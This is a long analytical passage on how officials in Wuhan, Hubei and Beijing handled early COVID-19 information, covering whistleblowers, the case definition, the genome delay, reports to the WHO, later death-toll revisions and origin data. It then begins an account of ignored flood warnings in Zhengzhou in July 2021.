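No laboratory made its results public. Vision Medicals considered its finding so significant that it phoned the doctor instead of sending a written result, and its executives travelled to Wuhan to discuss it. BGI's staff, by contrast, did not know that the virus had made many people ill. A source there told Caixin that the company received many sequencing jobs every day.

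Local investigators had evidence of contagion too. Yang told Peaple (2024), in *Dali Yang*, that Zhang's first three patients belonged to one family and that none had been to the market. Official guidance defined a cluster as two or more linked cases within two weeks, according to *Unknown Disease Outbreaks Detection*. On 30 December a joint provincial and city team concluded that there were no clusters, although it knew that several members of one family had fallen ill. Yang believes that China CDC's experts would probably have recognised human-to-human spread earlier if they had seen the team's report.

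### 30 December: two notices and a photograph

At 15:10 on 30 December, the city's health commission sent hospitals an urgent notice ordering them to search the past week's admissions for unexplained pneumonia and email it the results by 16:00. The commission clearly wanted the cases quickly, but Beijing could not see results sent this way. Someone posted the notice online twelve minutes after it was sent. A second notice, on treating the patients, went out at 18:50 and leaked within minutes.

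The false SARS result was spreading separately. Ai Fen, who headed the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, circled the words "SARS coronavirus" in red and sent a photograph of the report to a former classmate. She also alerted her superiors. The report passed between doctors until it reached Li Wenliang, an eye specialist at the same hospital. At 17:43 he told a chat group of old classmates that seven people from the market had SARS. An hour later he wrote that doctors had confirmed a coronavirus and were still identifying the type. He asked the group to warn their families but otherwise not to pass this on.

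According to Yang, Gao Fu saw the leaked notices in group chats that evening. He phoned the head of Wuhan's disease control centre, learned that cases were well above the reporting threshold, and alerted the National Health Commission, which sent experts to Wuhan the next morning. Hubei's officials maintained that the city and the province had informed China CDC in good time, and in February they gave Zhang an award for her report. China CDC has avoided saying that Wuhan notified it. Its deputy director, Feng Zijian, said only that the direct reporting system was "not activated that expeditiously".

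At 13:38 on 31 December the city's health commission published its first statement, which national officials later said they had ordered. The commission reported 27 cases of viral pneumonia and said investigators had found no clear human-to-human transmission and no infected medical staff. China CDC later traced 104 cases and 15 deaths to December.

### Li Wenliang, Ai Fen and the eight accused of spreading rumours

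Screenshots of Li's messages spread widely overnight. On the morning of 31 December his hospital's leaders questioned him, and later had him write an account of what he had done. On 3 January he spent about an hour at a police station, where an officer recorded his admission that posting about SARS had been wrong and gave him a letter of reprimand to sign. Li returned to work and on 6 January treated an 82-year-old eye patient, who developed a fever the next day. Li fell ill on 10 January and died on 7 February.

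Wuhan police also announced that they had summoned eight people for spreading unverified information. State media, including television, reported the punishment and warned the public against rumours. Most accounts count Li among the eight. Human Rights in China dates the announcement to 3 January and Li's reprimand to 5 January, but the letter he signed is dated 3 January.

Ai's hospital, not the police, punished her. Late on 1 January, its disciplinary office summoned her for the next morning. In an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Central Wuhan Hospital ER Head Whistleblower*, she said a hospital leader gave her the harshest reprimand of her career and accused her of spreading rumours. She was told to speak to the more than 200 people in her department one by one, with nothing in writing, and instruct them not to mention the disease to anyone, even their husbands. Censors removed the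 interview in March, and readers reposted it in emoji and ancient script to evade them.

The reprimands affected colleagues and the public, but they could not have hidden the outbreak from Beijing, because national experts were already in Wuhan when Ai and Li were reprimanded. Ai believed that her staff were more alert than those in other departments because of what she had seen, and that the whole hospital could have taken precautions from 1 January if its leaders had discussed her warning. By March, according to media reports, more than 200 of the hospital's staff had caught the virus. According to Liu, hospital leaders criticised one surgeon, Jiang Xueqing, for wearing a mask to a meeting. Jiang stopped wearing it and later died of COVID-19.

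Doctors at other hospitals also understood that they should not speak out. Yu Changping, a respiratory doctor at another Wuhan hospital, heard in early January that medical workers were infected. He told a Chinese newspaper that the disciplinary rules were clear, "so what could I say?"

### Who counted as a case

From 3 January, Wuhan's health commission counted patients as part of the outbreak only if they had been to the seafood market or in close contact with another patient who had. This rule excluded patients with no connection to the market, who would have been the most important evidence that the virus was spreading through the city.

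The rule also made the official theory look correct. Officials closed the market on 1 January. If animals there were the only source, new cases should soon have stopped, and under the rule they largely did. Hospitals went on admitting people with the same symptoms, but the rule left them out of the case count. A later study in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, found that a third of the first 41 confirmed patients had no direct link to the market. Wuhan's disease control centre later tested stored samples and found nine infected patients from six districts of the city, according to the South China Morning Post's *Signs that coronavirus was spreading in Wuhan earlier than thought, study finds*.

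Accounts differ on who chose the rule and why. Lv and colleagues blame the city's health commission, which they say made the market link compulsory by altering the national experts' diagnostic guidelines. Yang traces the rule to the first joint team from Hubei and Wuhan, and says some leading experts also wanted a narrow definition because they feared that, in flu season, a broader one would produce far too many suspected cases to test. Both explanations may be true. Experts could have proposed a narrow definition in good faith, and officials who wanted a low count would have had reason to keep it.

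Hospitals also needed permission to report. On 3 January, when some of the first cases finally went into the national system, a district disease control official told a doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital to report this "special contagious disease" only after superiors had given notice, according to a leaked hospital document. In the following days, a case needed approval from the city's health commission and then from the province's. Doctors at the hospital said that instructions to report cautiously turned into "trying not to report at all".

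### No new cases, 5 to 17 January

Each January, the legislatures and political advisory bodies of Chinese cities and provinces hold meetings known as the Two Sessions. Local leaders present their achievements and want no bad news. In 2020, Wuhan's meetings ran from 6 to 10 January, and Hubei province's, also held in Wuhan, ran from 11 to 17 January. Wuhan reported no new confirmed cases from 5 to 17 January.

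| Date | What the city announced | What others knew or later found |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | 27 cases, no infected medical staff | China CDC later counted 104 cases in December |
| 6–10 January | No updates during the city's meetings | Doctors at several hospitals suspected human-to-human spread |
| 11 January | 41 confirmed cases, no infected medical staff | The city had told a closed meeting the day before of over 100 further suspected cases |
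| 11–17 January | No new confirmed cases during the province's meetings | Patients overran a new fever clinic and isolation ward at Zhongnan Hospital |
| 18–20 January | 4, 17 and then 136 new cases | National experts concluded that the virus was spreading between people |

The account of the closed meeting comes from a doctor who attended it and spoke to Liu under a false name. The doctor said that visiting national experts demanded that the city announce suspected as well as confirmed cases. The city announced only the confirmed ones.

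Officials had one technical reason for caution. Hubei was using test kits made for SARS, and an audit on 10 January found that they often missed the new virus. Most Wuhan hospitals could not test for it until 27 January. In the first months of the outbreak, patients waited an average of 23.3 days between their first symptoms and a confirmed diagnosis. Counting only confirmed cases would therefore have given too low a total even if officials had been honest. But poor tests do not explain why Wuhan announced no new cases for almost two weeks, or why the numbers rose as soon as the meetings ended.

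The most damaging gap in reporting concerned infections among medical staff, because human-to-human spread is hard to deny when doctors and nurses catch a disease from patients. Members of the second national team, which arrived on 8 January, visited six hospitals and repeatedly asked whether any staff had fallen ill. An anonymous member said the answer was always no. Staff had fallen ill at several of those hospitals, according to The Japan Times (2020). Zhongnan Hospital had sent provincial leaders three reports warning that the disease was highly infectious. Its president, Wang Xinghuan, also sent officials a timeline of how SARS had grown from a cover-up into a crisis. The experts never visited him, though he was waiting for them.

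Slow testing also allowed the city to say for weeks that it had no confirmed infections among medical staff, while hospitals were treating staff whose colleagues believed they were infected. Li Wenliang, a doctor, was in his own hospital with pneumonia from 12 January but had no positive test until 31 January.

On 15 January the head of the National Health Commission suggested limits on mass gatherings and on travel out of the area, according to Lv and colleagues, but public events went ahead. City officials promoted holiday tourism with free tickets, and on 18 January the Baibuting neighbourhood held its annual New Year banquet.

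The denials ended on 19 January, when a third national team met Hubei's governor. Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his part in exposing SARS, led the team and had already heard from former students that the situation was far worse than officials admitted. According to a Chinese book written with Zhong's cooperation, another member, Zeng Guang, told the officials, "Today is your last chance to tell the truth." One official then conceded that 15 medical workers at Wuhan Union Hospital were probably infected.

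### Dali Yang's account and the charge of a cover-up

The Japan Times accuses officials in Wuhan and Beijing of having "concealed the extent of infections or refused to act on warnings". In his book *Wuhan: How the COVID-19 Outbreak in China Spiraled out of Control* (2024), Yang, who teaches at the University of Chicago, argues for a more complicated explanation, in which political pressure, broken procedure and expert groupthink all contributed and made one another worse.

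Wuhan had just hosted the World Military Games, and its officials were eager to boost the economy. The Two Sessions were about to begin, and the Lunar New Year holiday was near. Yang thinks officials may have understood, without needing an explicit order, that this was a bad time for bad news. Hospitals also had reason to keep quiet, since none wanted others to know that its doctors were infected. Lv and colleagues add that officials' careers depended most on social stability and economic growth, and that local officials put binding orders from their city's leaders before non-binding advice from the national health authorities.

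Procedure broke down when hospitals and local health officials did not use the national reporting system and kept information about the cases within the province. *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (Yang, 2026) compares the system to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. Yang argues that China had the data but that officials and experts interpreted it too narrowly.

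The charge of a cover-up leaves out groupthink. SARS had come from animals in markets, and most of the first patients in Wuhan had links to one. China CDC's experts therefore expected the new virus to spread poorly between people at first, which seemed to leave time to wait. Yang calls this "tunnel vision" (Steimer, 2024, *A professor's unique position helps him unravel the early days*). Xu Jianguo, a member of the first national team, told a Hong Kong newspaper that holiday travel could not possibly spread the disease widely. Wang Guangfa, a member of the second team, said that everyone had suspected contagion but that the investigations had not given clear results. Those results came from the local officials who had left out the patients without market links and the infected staff.

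Other evidence counts against a plan to hide everything from the start. The city investigated Zhang's patients on the day she reported them, warned hospitals within three days, published a statement and closed the market. Swaine (2020) judges that the central authorities generally followed their own crisis procedures, with initial reporting as the major exception. In the 117 pages leaked to it, CNN found no evidence of a deliberate attempt to obscure findings. However, the pages came from Hubei's disease control centre, which had only a minor role in the first investigation, so orders from the health commission or the party might never have reached its files.

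Lv and colleagues also reject the idea that local officials were covering up a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. They argue that the city had neither a reason nor the authority to protect the institute, which belongs to a national academy. They add that officials hiding a leak would not have tied the case definition to the market, but this argument is weaker, because blaming the market would have helped to hide a leak.

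Yang's account fits the evidence better than the simple charge, but the relative importance of the causes it describes changed over the weeks. Until about 26 December, the main failure was that doctors had not recognised a new disease. From 27 December, local officials knew of a dangerous outbreak and chose to keep it out of the system that would have alerted Beijing, although they may have expected the outbreak to die out, as bird flu had done before. By the second week of January, provincial leaders had Zhongnan Hospital's warnings, while visiting experts were told that no staff were ill. Some people in that chain were concealing what they knew. Steimer reports a more serious allegation from Yang's research, that provincial authorities apparently removed some cases from the direct reporting system before Beijing received them.

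Groupthink is also a limited excuse, because people with less information took the danger more seriously. Yuen Kwok-yung, an infectious disease specialist in Hong Kong, heard from mainland researchers in late December about a suspected SARS-like virus. He said in Caixin's *Exclusive Q&A With Hong Kong's Yuen Kwok-yung* (2020) that he helped persuade Hong Kong to activate its epidemic response by 4 January.

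### The mayor's defence, the inquiry and the dismissals

Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on television that the city needed authorisation to disclose what it knew, and the infectious disease law gave this defence some support. But the defence covers only what the city told the public. No law stopped hospitals from entering cases in the national system or required officials to tell visiting experts that medical staff were well. At the January meetings, Zhou presented plans to modernise the city's medical facilities but did not publicly mention a health crisis, according to the International Bar Association's *Wuhan's whistleblowers*.

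Li's death on 7 February caused such public anger that the National Supervisory Commission, the state's top anti-corruption body, opened an inquiry the same day. In their report, published on 19 March, the investigators found that Li had not meant to disturb public order and that his messages had helped draw attention to the outbreak, but they criticised him for passing on unverified information that was partly wrong. They called the letter of reprimand improper and found that the officer had signed it for a colleague who was not in the room. That evening the police withdrew the letter and apologised to Li's family. They punished the police station's deputy head and gave the officer a warning, according to China Daily's *Probe finds reprimand of doctor inappropriate*.

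The report shows how an official statement helped to silence a true warning. When the police acted against Li, they relied partly on the health commission's 31 December announcement that there was no clear spread between people. The investigators did not ask whether the commission knew at the time that this was wrong.

The investigators limited their findings to Li's case and said that other authorities would look into slow responses elsewhere. China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) describes the report as an attempt to claim Li for the Communist Party, since it insisted that he was a loyal member and not an opponent of the system. The China Project's *CCP report on death of Dr. Li Wenliang scapegoats Wuhan police* makes the other common criticism, that the report blamed the local police for the failures of others.

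The central leadership dismissed two health officials and then the party secretaries of Hubei and Wuhan, but it published no investigation of the outbreak comparable to the State Council's report on Tianjin. So much of the evidence about who gave which order still comes from leaked documents, anonymous doctors and Chinese reporters who worked before censorship tightened.

### What earlier action might have prevented

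According to early models, China would have had 66% fewer cases if it had started its containment measures one week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had started three weeks earlier. The International Bar Association attributes the 95% figure to researchers at the University of Southampton.

Such figures depend heavily on the assumed rate of growth. If an epidemic triples every week, starting the same measures one week sooner makes it a third as large, a cut of about 67%. Starting them three weeks sooner makes it one twenty-seventh as large, a cut of about 96%. Another model, cited in *China's Fight Against COVID-19*, estimated that a further delay of five days would have tripled the epidemic.

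The models also assume that the government would have taken the same measures on the earlier date, including restricting travel and isolating patients. Three weeks before the lockdown was 2 January, when officials knew of only a few dozen cases. Even with perfectly honest reports, the government would probably not have sealed off a city of 11 million that day, and Yang agrees that nobody could have expected it to. The 95% figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the cases that honest reporting would have prevented. The estimate for one week is more realistic, because by 16 January doctors at several hospitals were sure that the disease was contagious.

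Yang believes that weaker measures could still have achieved a lot. He argues that Chinese people remembered SARS, and that many would have worn masks and taken other precautions if the authorities had said plainly that a similar virus was circulating. The authorities could also have closed off single neighbourhoods. A public warning at that point would have come before most of the holiday travel. *How the Virus Got Out* reports that about 7 million people left Wuhan in January before the restrictions began.

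Whether this would have prevented a pandemic is much less certain. Yang sees "a real chance" that three more weeks would have been enough. Yanzhong Huang, a health policy expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CNN that even complete transparency would probably not have been. The models cannot settle the question because they estimate cases within China, and a few infected travellers could still have started outbreaks abroad.

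## Beijing, January 2020 and after: what the central government knew and when it told others

Officials in Wuhan misled visiting experts about infected hospital staff, but they were never Beijing's only source. The National Health Commission, the central agency that oversees China's health system, had a team in the city from 31 December 2019. Over the next three weeks it also heard from laboratories in Wuhan and Shanghai and learned of an infected traveller in Thailand. It then decided how much to tell the Chinese public and the World Health Organization (WHO).

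The Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, a state research body in Beijing, had evidence even earlier. Vision Medicals, the Guangzhou laboratory that identified a SARS-like coronavirus on 27 December, shared its data with the academy. According to Global Voices' *China censors report of how authorities hid COVID-19 genome sequence test result* (2020), which summarises a Caixin report censored in China, China CDC also received the results that day. Caixin's English version mentions only the academy, and China CDC's director, Gao Fu, learned of the outbreak from leaked notices three days later, so the result probably never reached him. Swaine (2020), in *Chinese Crisis Decision Making*, found it unclear whether the academy responded.

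### The orders of 1 and 3 January

On 1 January an official at Hubei's health commission phoned a genomics company and told it to stop testing samples of the new disease, destroy those it held and report any future results to the authorities, an employee told Caixin. Two days later the National Health Commission issued a similar order nationwide. U.S. Right to Know, an American advocacy group, obtained the text through a lawsuit and translated it by machine (*Beijing ordered destruction of early coronavirus samples, secret memo shows*). Laboratories had to send their samples to government-designated institutions or destroy them "on the spot". Nobody could release information about the disease without authorisation, and the commission promised inspections and severe punishment. According to The Independent, the head of Guangdong's health commission led a team to seize Vision Medicals' sample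 on orders from Beijing.

The commission defends the order as a safety measure. *COVID-19* (Cui, 2020) quotes a commission official, Liu Dengfeng, as saying that the commission had classed the unknown pathogen as highly infectious and wanted to prevent leaks. Officials also said they wanted consistent results from four state laboratories working at the same time, according to *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), an Associated Press investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times.

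Safety is a good reason to restrict samples, since a commercial laboratory may not be equipped to store a live SARS-like virus, but it hardly justifies a ban on publishing genome sequences, which cannot infect anyone. The copy of the order that Caixin saw named no designated laboratories, so a firm could comply more easily by destroying its samples than by handing them over. Because the ban on publishing came from Beijing, pressure from Wuhan's officials cannot explain why laboratories in other cities kept quiet.

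### Nine days between decoding and publication

Laboratories need a virus's genome, its full genetic code, to design a reliable test for it. Three Chinese teams had all or nearly all of the new virus's genome by 5 January. The dates below come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020), a chronology written for the US Congress.

| Team | When it had the genome | When the genome became public |
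|---|---|---|
| Wuhan Institute of Virology | 2 January | 11 or 12 January |
| China CDC | 3 January, according to an article by its own experts; 7 January, according to official timelines | 11 or 12 January |
| Zhang Yongzhen's team, Shanghai | 5 January | 11 January |

Zhang, a virologist, received samples from Wuhan Central Hospital on the day of the national order. After his team had sequenced the virus, he told the health authorities in Shanghai and Beijing that it resembled SARS and spread through the respiratory tract. His centre also recommended protective measures in public places. China CDC raised its internal emergency level on 6 January but had no authority to alert the public. Zhang's team deposited the genome in an American database without making it public and submitted a paper to the journal *Nature*. On 11 January Edward Holmes, a colleague at the University of Sydney, posted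 the sequence online for the team.

The next day the Shanghai authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". The South China Morning Post, which first reported the closure, could not establish whether the publication was the reason. The Congressional Research Service notes that official Chinese timelines omit the team's work.

The Associated Press reported that China held back the genome for more than a week after three government laboratories had decoded it. It attributed the delay to tight control of information and competition within China's public health system. Its own dates support the claim of more than a week for the first laboratory, which finished nine days before publication, but the other two may have finished only six days before.

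Literary Hub's *How Virologists in China Worked to Warn the World About COVID-19* gives a more sympathetic explanation. The first published SARS genome, in 2003, had contained mistakes, and the Wuhan institute did not want to repeat them. The commission had several laboratories work independently and then compared their versions. But the institute's leading coronavirus researcher, Shi Zhengli, had a confirmed genome by 6 January and still did not release it. Concern for accuracy can therefore explain the first four days of the delay, but hardly the next five. According to the same account, China CDC sent its sequences to an international database late on 9 January, before Zhang's team published. If so, the government had begun to release the genome before Zhang's publication put pressure on it to do so, although other scientists could not yet use the sequences.

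The delay in publishing the genome held up testing abroad. China had its first test kits by 10 January, while the WHO published a test protocol on 13 January, two days after the genome came out. Scientists in Bangkok found a new coronavirus in a woman who had flown from Wuhan on 8 January, but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. Publishing the genome by 6 January could have given foreign laboratories a test about five days sooner, though it would not have shown how easily the virus spread, which was more important.

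### What Beijing knew by 14 January

Xi Jinping, China's leader, gave instructions on the outbreak on 7 January at a meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest decision-making body. State media did not mention the instructions at the time. The public learned of them on 15 February, when the party released a speech in which Xi described giving them. The party's account does not reveal what Xi had been told or exactly what he ordered. It shows that the top leadership knew of the outbreak, but not that they knew the virus was contagious.

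The Thai case, confirmed on 13 January, changed the commission's assessment. The next day its head, Ma Xiaowei, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. The Associated Press' *China didn’t warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days* describes a leaked memo of the meeting, which two other people familiar with it confirmed. Ma called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS and said it was likely to become a major public health event. According to the memo, clusters of cases suggested that "human-to-human transmission is possible", and holiday travel created a high risk of spread. All localities were to prepare for a pandemic.

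The commission's public line over the next six days was much calmer than its private one.

| Date | Inside the government | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Ma tells the provinces to prepare for a pandemic | A notice about the meeting appears only in February, without key details |
| 15 January | China CDC begins its highest level of emergency response and sets up 14 working groups | Li Qun, who leads emergency planning for that response, tells state television that the risk of sustained human-to-human spread is low |
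| After the teleconference | The commission sends provinces 63 pages of instructions, telling hospitals to open fever clinics and staff to wear protective gear | It marks the pages "not to be publicly disclosed" |
| 19 January | The third expert team concludes that the virus is spreading between people | State media still quote experts who call the disease preventable and controllable |
| 20 January | Premier Li Keqiang and other State Council leaders order national control measures | Zhong Nanshan confirms human-to-human spread on television, and Xi comments publicly for the first time |

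The Associated Press wrote that officials had "secretly determined they likely were facing a pandemic". That is somewhat stronger than the memo, in which Ma told officials to prepare for one and treated human-to-human spread as possible. That possibility was not a complete secret. A commission official told visitors from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan on 13 or 14 January that limited human-to-human transmission could not be excluded, and a WHO expert said much the same to the press on 14 January. Beijing did hide how seriously it took the danger. Nothing Li Qun said on television indicated that Li's agency had just gone to its highest alert.

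More than 3,000 people caught the virus during the six days, according to the Associated Press, which relied on internal documents and retrospective estimates. Daniel Mattingly, a political scientist at Yale, guessed that leaders wanted calm before the national political meetings in March. Ray Yip, who once headed the US disease control agency's office in China, defended the timing, arguing that officials were taking the right steps even if their public statements fell short. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, said health officials can lose the public's trust if they raise an alarm too early. These are reasonable defences of a short delay in declaring an emergency, but not of Li's statement. The commission could have told the public what it told the provinces, that contagion was possible and that people should take care while experts investigated.

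The central record before 14 January was also incomplete. China CDC registered no new cases from Wuhan for almost two weeks, and the Associated Press could not tell whether local officials had failed to report them or national officials had failed to record them. In at least one instance, the failure seems to have been at the national level. Yuen Kwok-yung, the Hong Kong specialist, confirmed on 12 January that six members of a family in Shenzhen had the virus. He said he told disease control offices at every level, including Beijing, but China CDC's internal figures did not include the family. Shenzhen recorded its first confirmed case a week later.

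### What China told the WHO

Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among 196 countries, a government must tell the WHO about a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. An event qualifies if it meets two of four conditions: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, and it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. By 31 December, Chinese officials knew of 27 patients with an unexplained pneumonia and had laboratory evidence of a SARS-like virus, which arguably met the first two conditions.

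Yet the WHO seems to have learned of the outbreak on its own. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an inquiry for the WHO's member states, describes three ways the news arrived in its main report, *COVID-19* (2021). On 31 December the WHO's headquarters picked up a translated news story from ProMED, an online service that tracks outbreaks. Taiwan's disease control agency asked the WHO about similar reports, and the WHO's office in China noticed the statement on the Wuhan health commission's website. China's claim to have reported the outbreak at once is therefore true only if a city's public notice counts as a report to the WHO.

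The regulations also give a government 24 hours to answer when the WHO asks it to verify an outbreak. China first briefed the WHO on 3 January, reporting 44 cases. Whether that was late depends on when the WHO made its formal request. Michael Ryan, the WHO's emergencies chief, dated it to 1 January, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found that the WHO asked for information on 1 January but invoked the verification rule only on 3 January. By that account, China replied the same day.

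More briefings followed on 11 and 16 January, but China handed over a fuller list of cases only on the 16th. WHO staff first visited Wuhan on 20 and 21 January. When the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, met Xi in Beijing on 28 January, they were still discussing whether China would share biological samples.

The WHO praised China in public throughout, but its officials voiced frustration in internal meetings, according to recordings that the Associated Press obtained. Gauden Galea, the WHO's top official in China, complained that "they're giving it to us 15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. Ryan said it was time to "shift gears" and press for more, and worried that people would blame the WHO if something went wrong. He argued that the WHO could best protect China by doing its own analysis, because other countries would otherwise act on their doubts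 about how the virus spread.

The recordings are evidence against US President Donald Trump's 2020 accusation that the WHO helped China hide the outbreak. The Associated Press concluded that China gave the WHO only the minimum information it had to, and that the WHO flattered China in the hope of getting more. The WHO has no power to compel a government to share data. But its praise did harm, since other governments had no way to know that the people assessing the risk for them were short of information.

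### The Independent Panel's findings and China's answer

The Independent Panel was led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. In its *Second report on progress* (January 2021), the panel found it clear that both local and national health authorities in China could have acted more forcefully in January 2020. It also found that Chinese authorities and the WHO could have warned of human-to-human spread sooner and more strongly if they had taken precautions based on early, unconfirmed evidence.

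The main report, published four months later, credits Wuhan's doctors with noticing and reporting the unusual cases quickly, but describes the wider response as a mix of early action and "delay, hesitation, and denial". In a companion volume, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), the panel concluded that information about cases had not been available quickly enough and that some international rules on sharing it were too vague. The panel did not set out to assign blame, and acknowledged that it was using hindsight to judge decisions made under great uncertainty.

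The panel was as critical of other governments. By 30 January the WHO had declared an international emergency, and China had reported about 20,000 confirmed or suspected cases. Most countries still waited, and the panel called February 2020 "a lost month". China's delays therefore cannot account for all the harm abroad, though they took away time that other countries might have used.

China gave its own account in a white paper from the State Council Information Office, *Fighting Covid-19* (2020), which maintains that the government informed the WHO and other countries promptly and shared its experience "without reserve". CGTN's *White Paper 'Fighting COVID-19'* (2020), a state media summary, adds that China's rules allowed no withholding, under-reporting or delay in reporting infections. The white paper's dated entries agree with outside chronologies on most events but are selective. The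 3 January entry covers the parallel testing of samples but omits the ban on publication. The 12 January entry credits three official institutes with submitting the genome to the WHO but leaves out Zhang's release the day before. The 14 January entry stresses that the commission spoke of "great uncertainty" and could not rule out further spread, but does not mention Ma's comparison with SARS.

The government's white paper lists Xi's instructions of 7 January and a State Council meeting on 13 January, presumably to show that its leaders acted early. These entries also make it harder to argue that central leaders were unaware of the outbreak.

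Swaine makes the best case for Beijing. He found no clear proof that officials deliberately covered up an outbreak they knew to be deadly and highly contagious. He argues that the panic over SARS gave them reason to insist on strict criteria and expert agreement before announcing anything. The speed of the government's response after 19 January supports him. Zhong's team reported to the vice-premier responsible for health and then to a State Council meeting under Li Keqiang, which accepted advice to let nobody in or out of Wuhan. Xi ordered the restrictions on 22 January, and the city closed the next morning. A leadership determined to hide the epidemic would have been very unlikely to seal off 11 million people three days after confirming that it was contagious.

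This is a good argument against the idea that Beijing knew everything from the start, but it does not excuse what the central authorities withheld. By 5 January the commission had Zhang's warning of a SARS-like respiratory virus, and by 14 January it was preparing for a pandemic. It was still waiting for proof of human-to-human spread, so it had a strong warning sign rather than an established fact. Among the central decisions of that month, holding back the genome comes closest to concealment, because the laboratories already had it, other countries needed it, and the commission controlled its release.

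Beijing nevertheless punished only local officials, which Swaine sees as an apparent attempt to deflect blame from the top. In February 2020 Xi acknowledged that the response in some places had been confused, and called for stronger laws and better early warning. Yang notes that Xi treated the failures as fixable gaps in the system, not as a result of pressure on officials to put stability first. The two most important legal changes, a revised infectious disease law and a new law on public health emergencies, came only in 2025. Yang thinks the reforms have made the health system more capable and coherent, but that the political constraints that undermined it in Wuhan remain.

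### The 1,290 deaths added in April 2020

On 17 April 2020, Wuhan's epidemic control headquarters raised the city's death toll by 1,290, from 2,579 to 3,869, a 50% increase. It also added 325 cases, for a total of 50,333. Officials said some patients had died at home because hospitals were full early in the outbreak, and overworked staff had reported some deaths late, wrongly or not at all. They also said some hospitals were not connected to the epidemic reporting network, and some death records were incomplete or wrong. China's foreign ministry denied any concealment.

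If the city's explanation is right, these deaths were reported late or omitted, not concealed. That is plausible for a city where patients waited weeks for a diagnosis. However, deaths at home do not appear to have been the main cause, because someone who died at home without a test would normally have been missing from the case count too, and the city added four times as many deaths as cases. Unless officials also removed many cases from the count, most of the added deaths were of people already recorded as infected, whose deaths hospitals or health officials had not recorded. They may have been overworked, as the city said, or someone may have wanted a lower toll. The published totals are not enough to determine which.

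The correction to Wuhan's death toll is evidence of some willingness to admit error, since nobody outside the government could have forced the city to publish it. But it came nine days after the city reopened, when a higher toll no longer risked causing panic or exposing an ongoing failure.

### Data on the virus's origins

Scientists tracing the virus's origin need samples and records from the first weeks, but much of this material is missing or unavailable. Virginie Courtier-Orgogozo, a French evolutionary biologist, told U.S. Right to Know that doctors had sampled at least 100 people who fell ill in December 2019, but that foreign researchers could use only about 20 genome sequences from them. The order of 3 January may have contributed to these gaps, although American intelligence officials cautioned against overstating the importance of the samples that laboratories destroyed. China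 CDC told state media that 33 of 585 samples from the Huanan market had tested positive, but had not published the details by May 2020.

In June 2020 a US database withdrew early SARS-CoV-2 sequences at the request of the Chinese researcher who had submitted them three months earlier (Chang and Langreth, 2021). Jesse Bloom, an American virologist who recovered some of the sequences, argued that the researchers had removed them to obscure their existence. *A critical reexamination of recovered SARS-CoV-2 sequencing data* (2024) challenges that argument. The withdrawal is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate obstruction than the January order, whose text is explicit.

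In June 2025 the WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported that most of the available evidence suggested that the virus had passed to humans from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident because it lacked the information to investigate one. The WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on the animals sold at Wuhan's markets, and records of the research and safety conditions at the city's laboratories, but China had not provided them. Two months earlier, the Chinese government had published another white paper, maintaining that it had shared its data openly and suggesting that the virus might have appeared first in the United States.

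## Zhengzhou, July 2021: warnings not acted on and deaths not reported

Chinese officials kept early evidence about COVID-19 from people who could have used it, but the weather bureau in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, posted its warnings online. Between 17 and 20 July 2021, the city received almost as much rain as it normally gets in a year. Floods filled its tunnels and swept through villages in the hills to the west. Of the 398 people who died or went missing in Henan, 380 were in Zhengzhou.

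City leaders did not act on the warnings, and officials then hid many of the deaths from higher levels of government. The two failures need separate explanations, because the leaders who ignored the forecast on 19 July had no deaths to hide yet. The fullest account of both comes from the State Council investigation released on 21 January 2022. An official from the investigation team explained its findings in Zhengzhou Daily's *国务院调查组相关负责人就河南郑州“7·20”特大暴雨灾害调查工作答记者问* (2022). The team read more than 90,000 documents and held over 450 interviews. It included representatives of Henan's provincial government and the national weather service, and the finding that city leaders ignored good advice reflects well on both.

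### Eighteen hours from the first red warning to the top response

Chinese weather bureaus grade their rain warnings blue, yellow, orange and red. A red warning means more than 100 mm of rain within three hours (Tao and Han, 2022, *Emergency Response, Influence and Lessons in the 2021 Compound Disaster in Henan*). Zhengzhou's flood control headquarters separately sets the level of the flood response, from IV, the lowest, to I. The table puts the red warnings that Tao and Han list beside the city's response, which Zhengzhou Daily, the city party committee's newspaper, reported on 21 July 2021.

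| Time | Red warnings from the city's weather bureau | The city's flood response |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 16:00 | | Emergency meeting on flood control |
| 19 July, 21:59 | First | Level IV |
| 20 July, 06:02 | Second | Level IV |
| 20 July, 08:30 | | Another emergency meeting |
| 20 July, 09:08 | Third | Level IV |
| 20 July, 11:00 | | Raised to level II |
| 20 July, 11:50 | Fourth | Level II |
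| 20 July, 16:01 | Fifth | Level II |
| 20 July, 16:30 | | Raised to level I |
| 20 July, 21:32 | Sixth | Level I |
| 21 July, 00:25 | Seventh | Level I |

The city issued three red warnings while its flood response was at the lowest level, and it raised the response to the highest level eighteen and a half hours after the first red warning. In the four hilly county-level cities that Zhengzhou administers, 251 people died or went missing, and the investigators found that over 90% of these losses occurred between 13:00 and 15:00 on 20 July. At least 226 people, most of the city's victims, were therefore dead or missing before the highest-level response began.

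Tao and Han put the top response at 17:00, but the city's notice and the investigators both give 16:30. Dialogue Earth's *Improving China’s extreme weather response* counts ten red warnings from the city on 20 July alone. The investigators call the 16:01 warning the fifth, which agrees with Tao and Han's shorter list.

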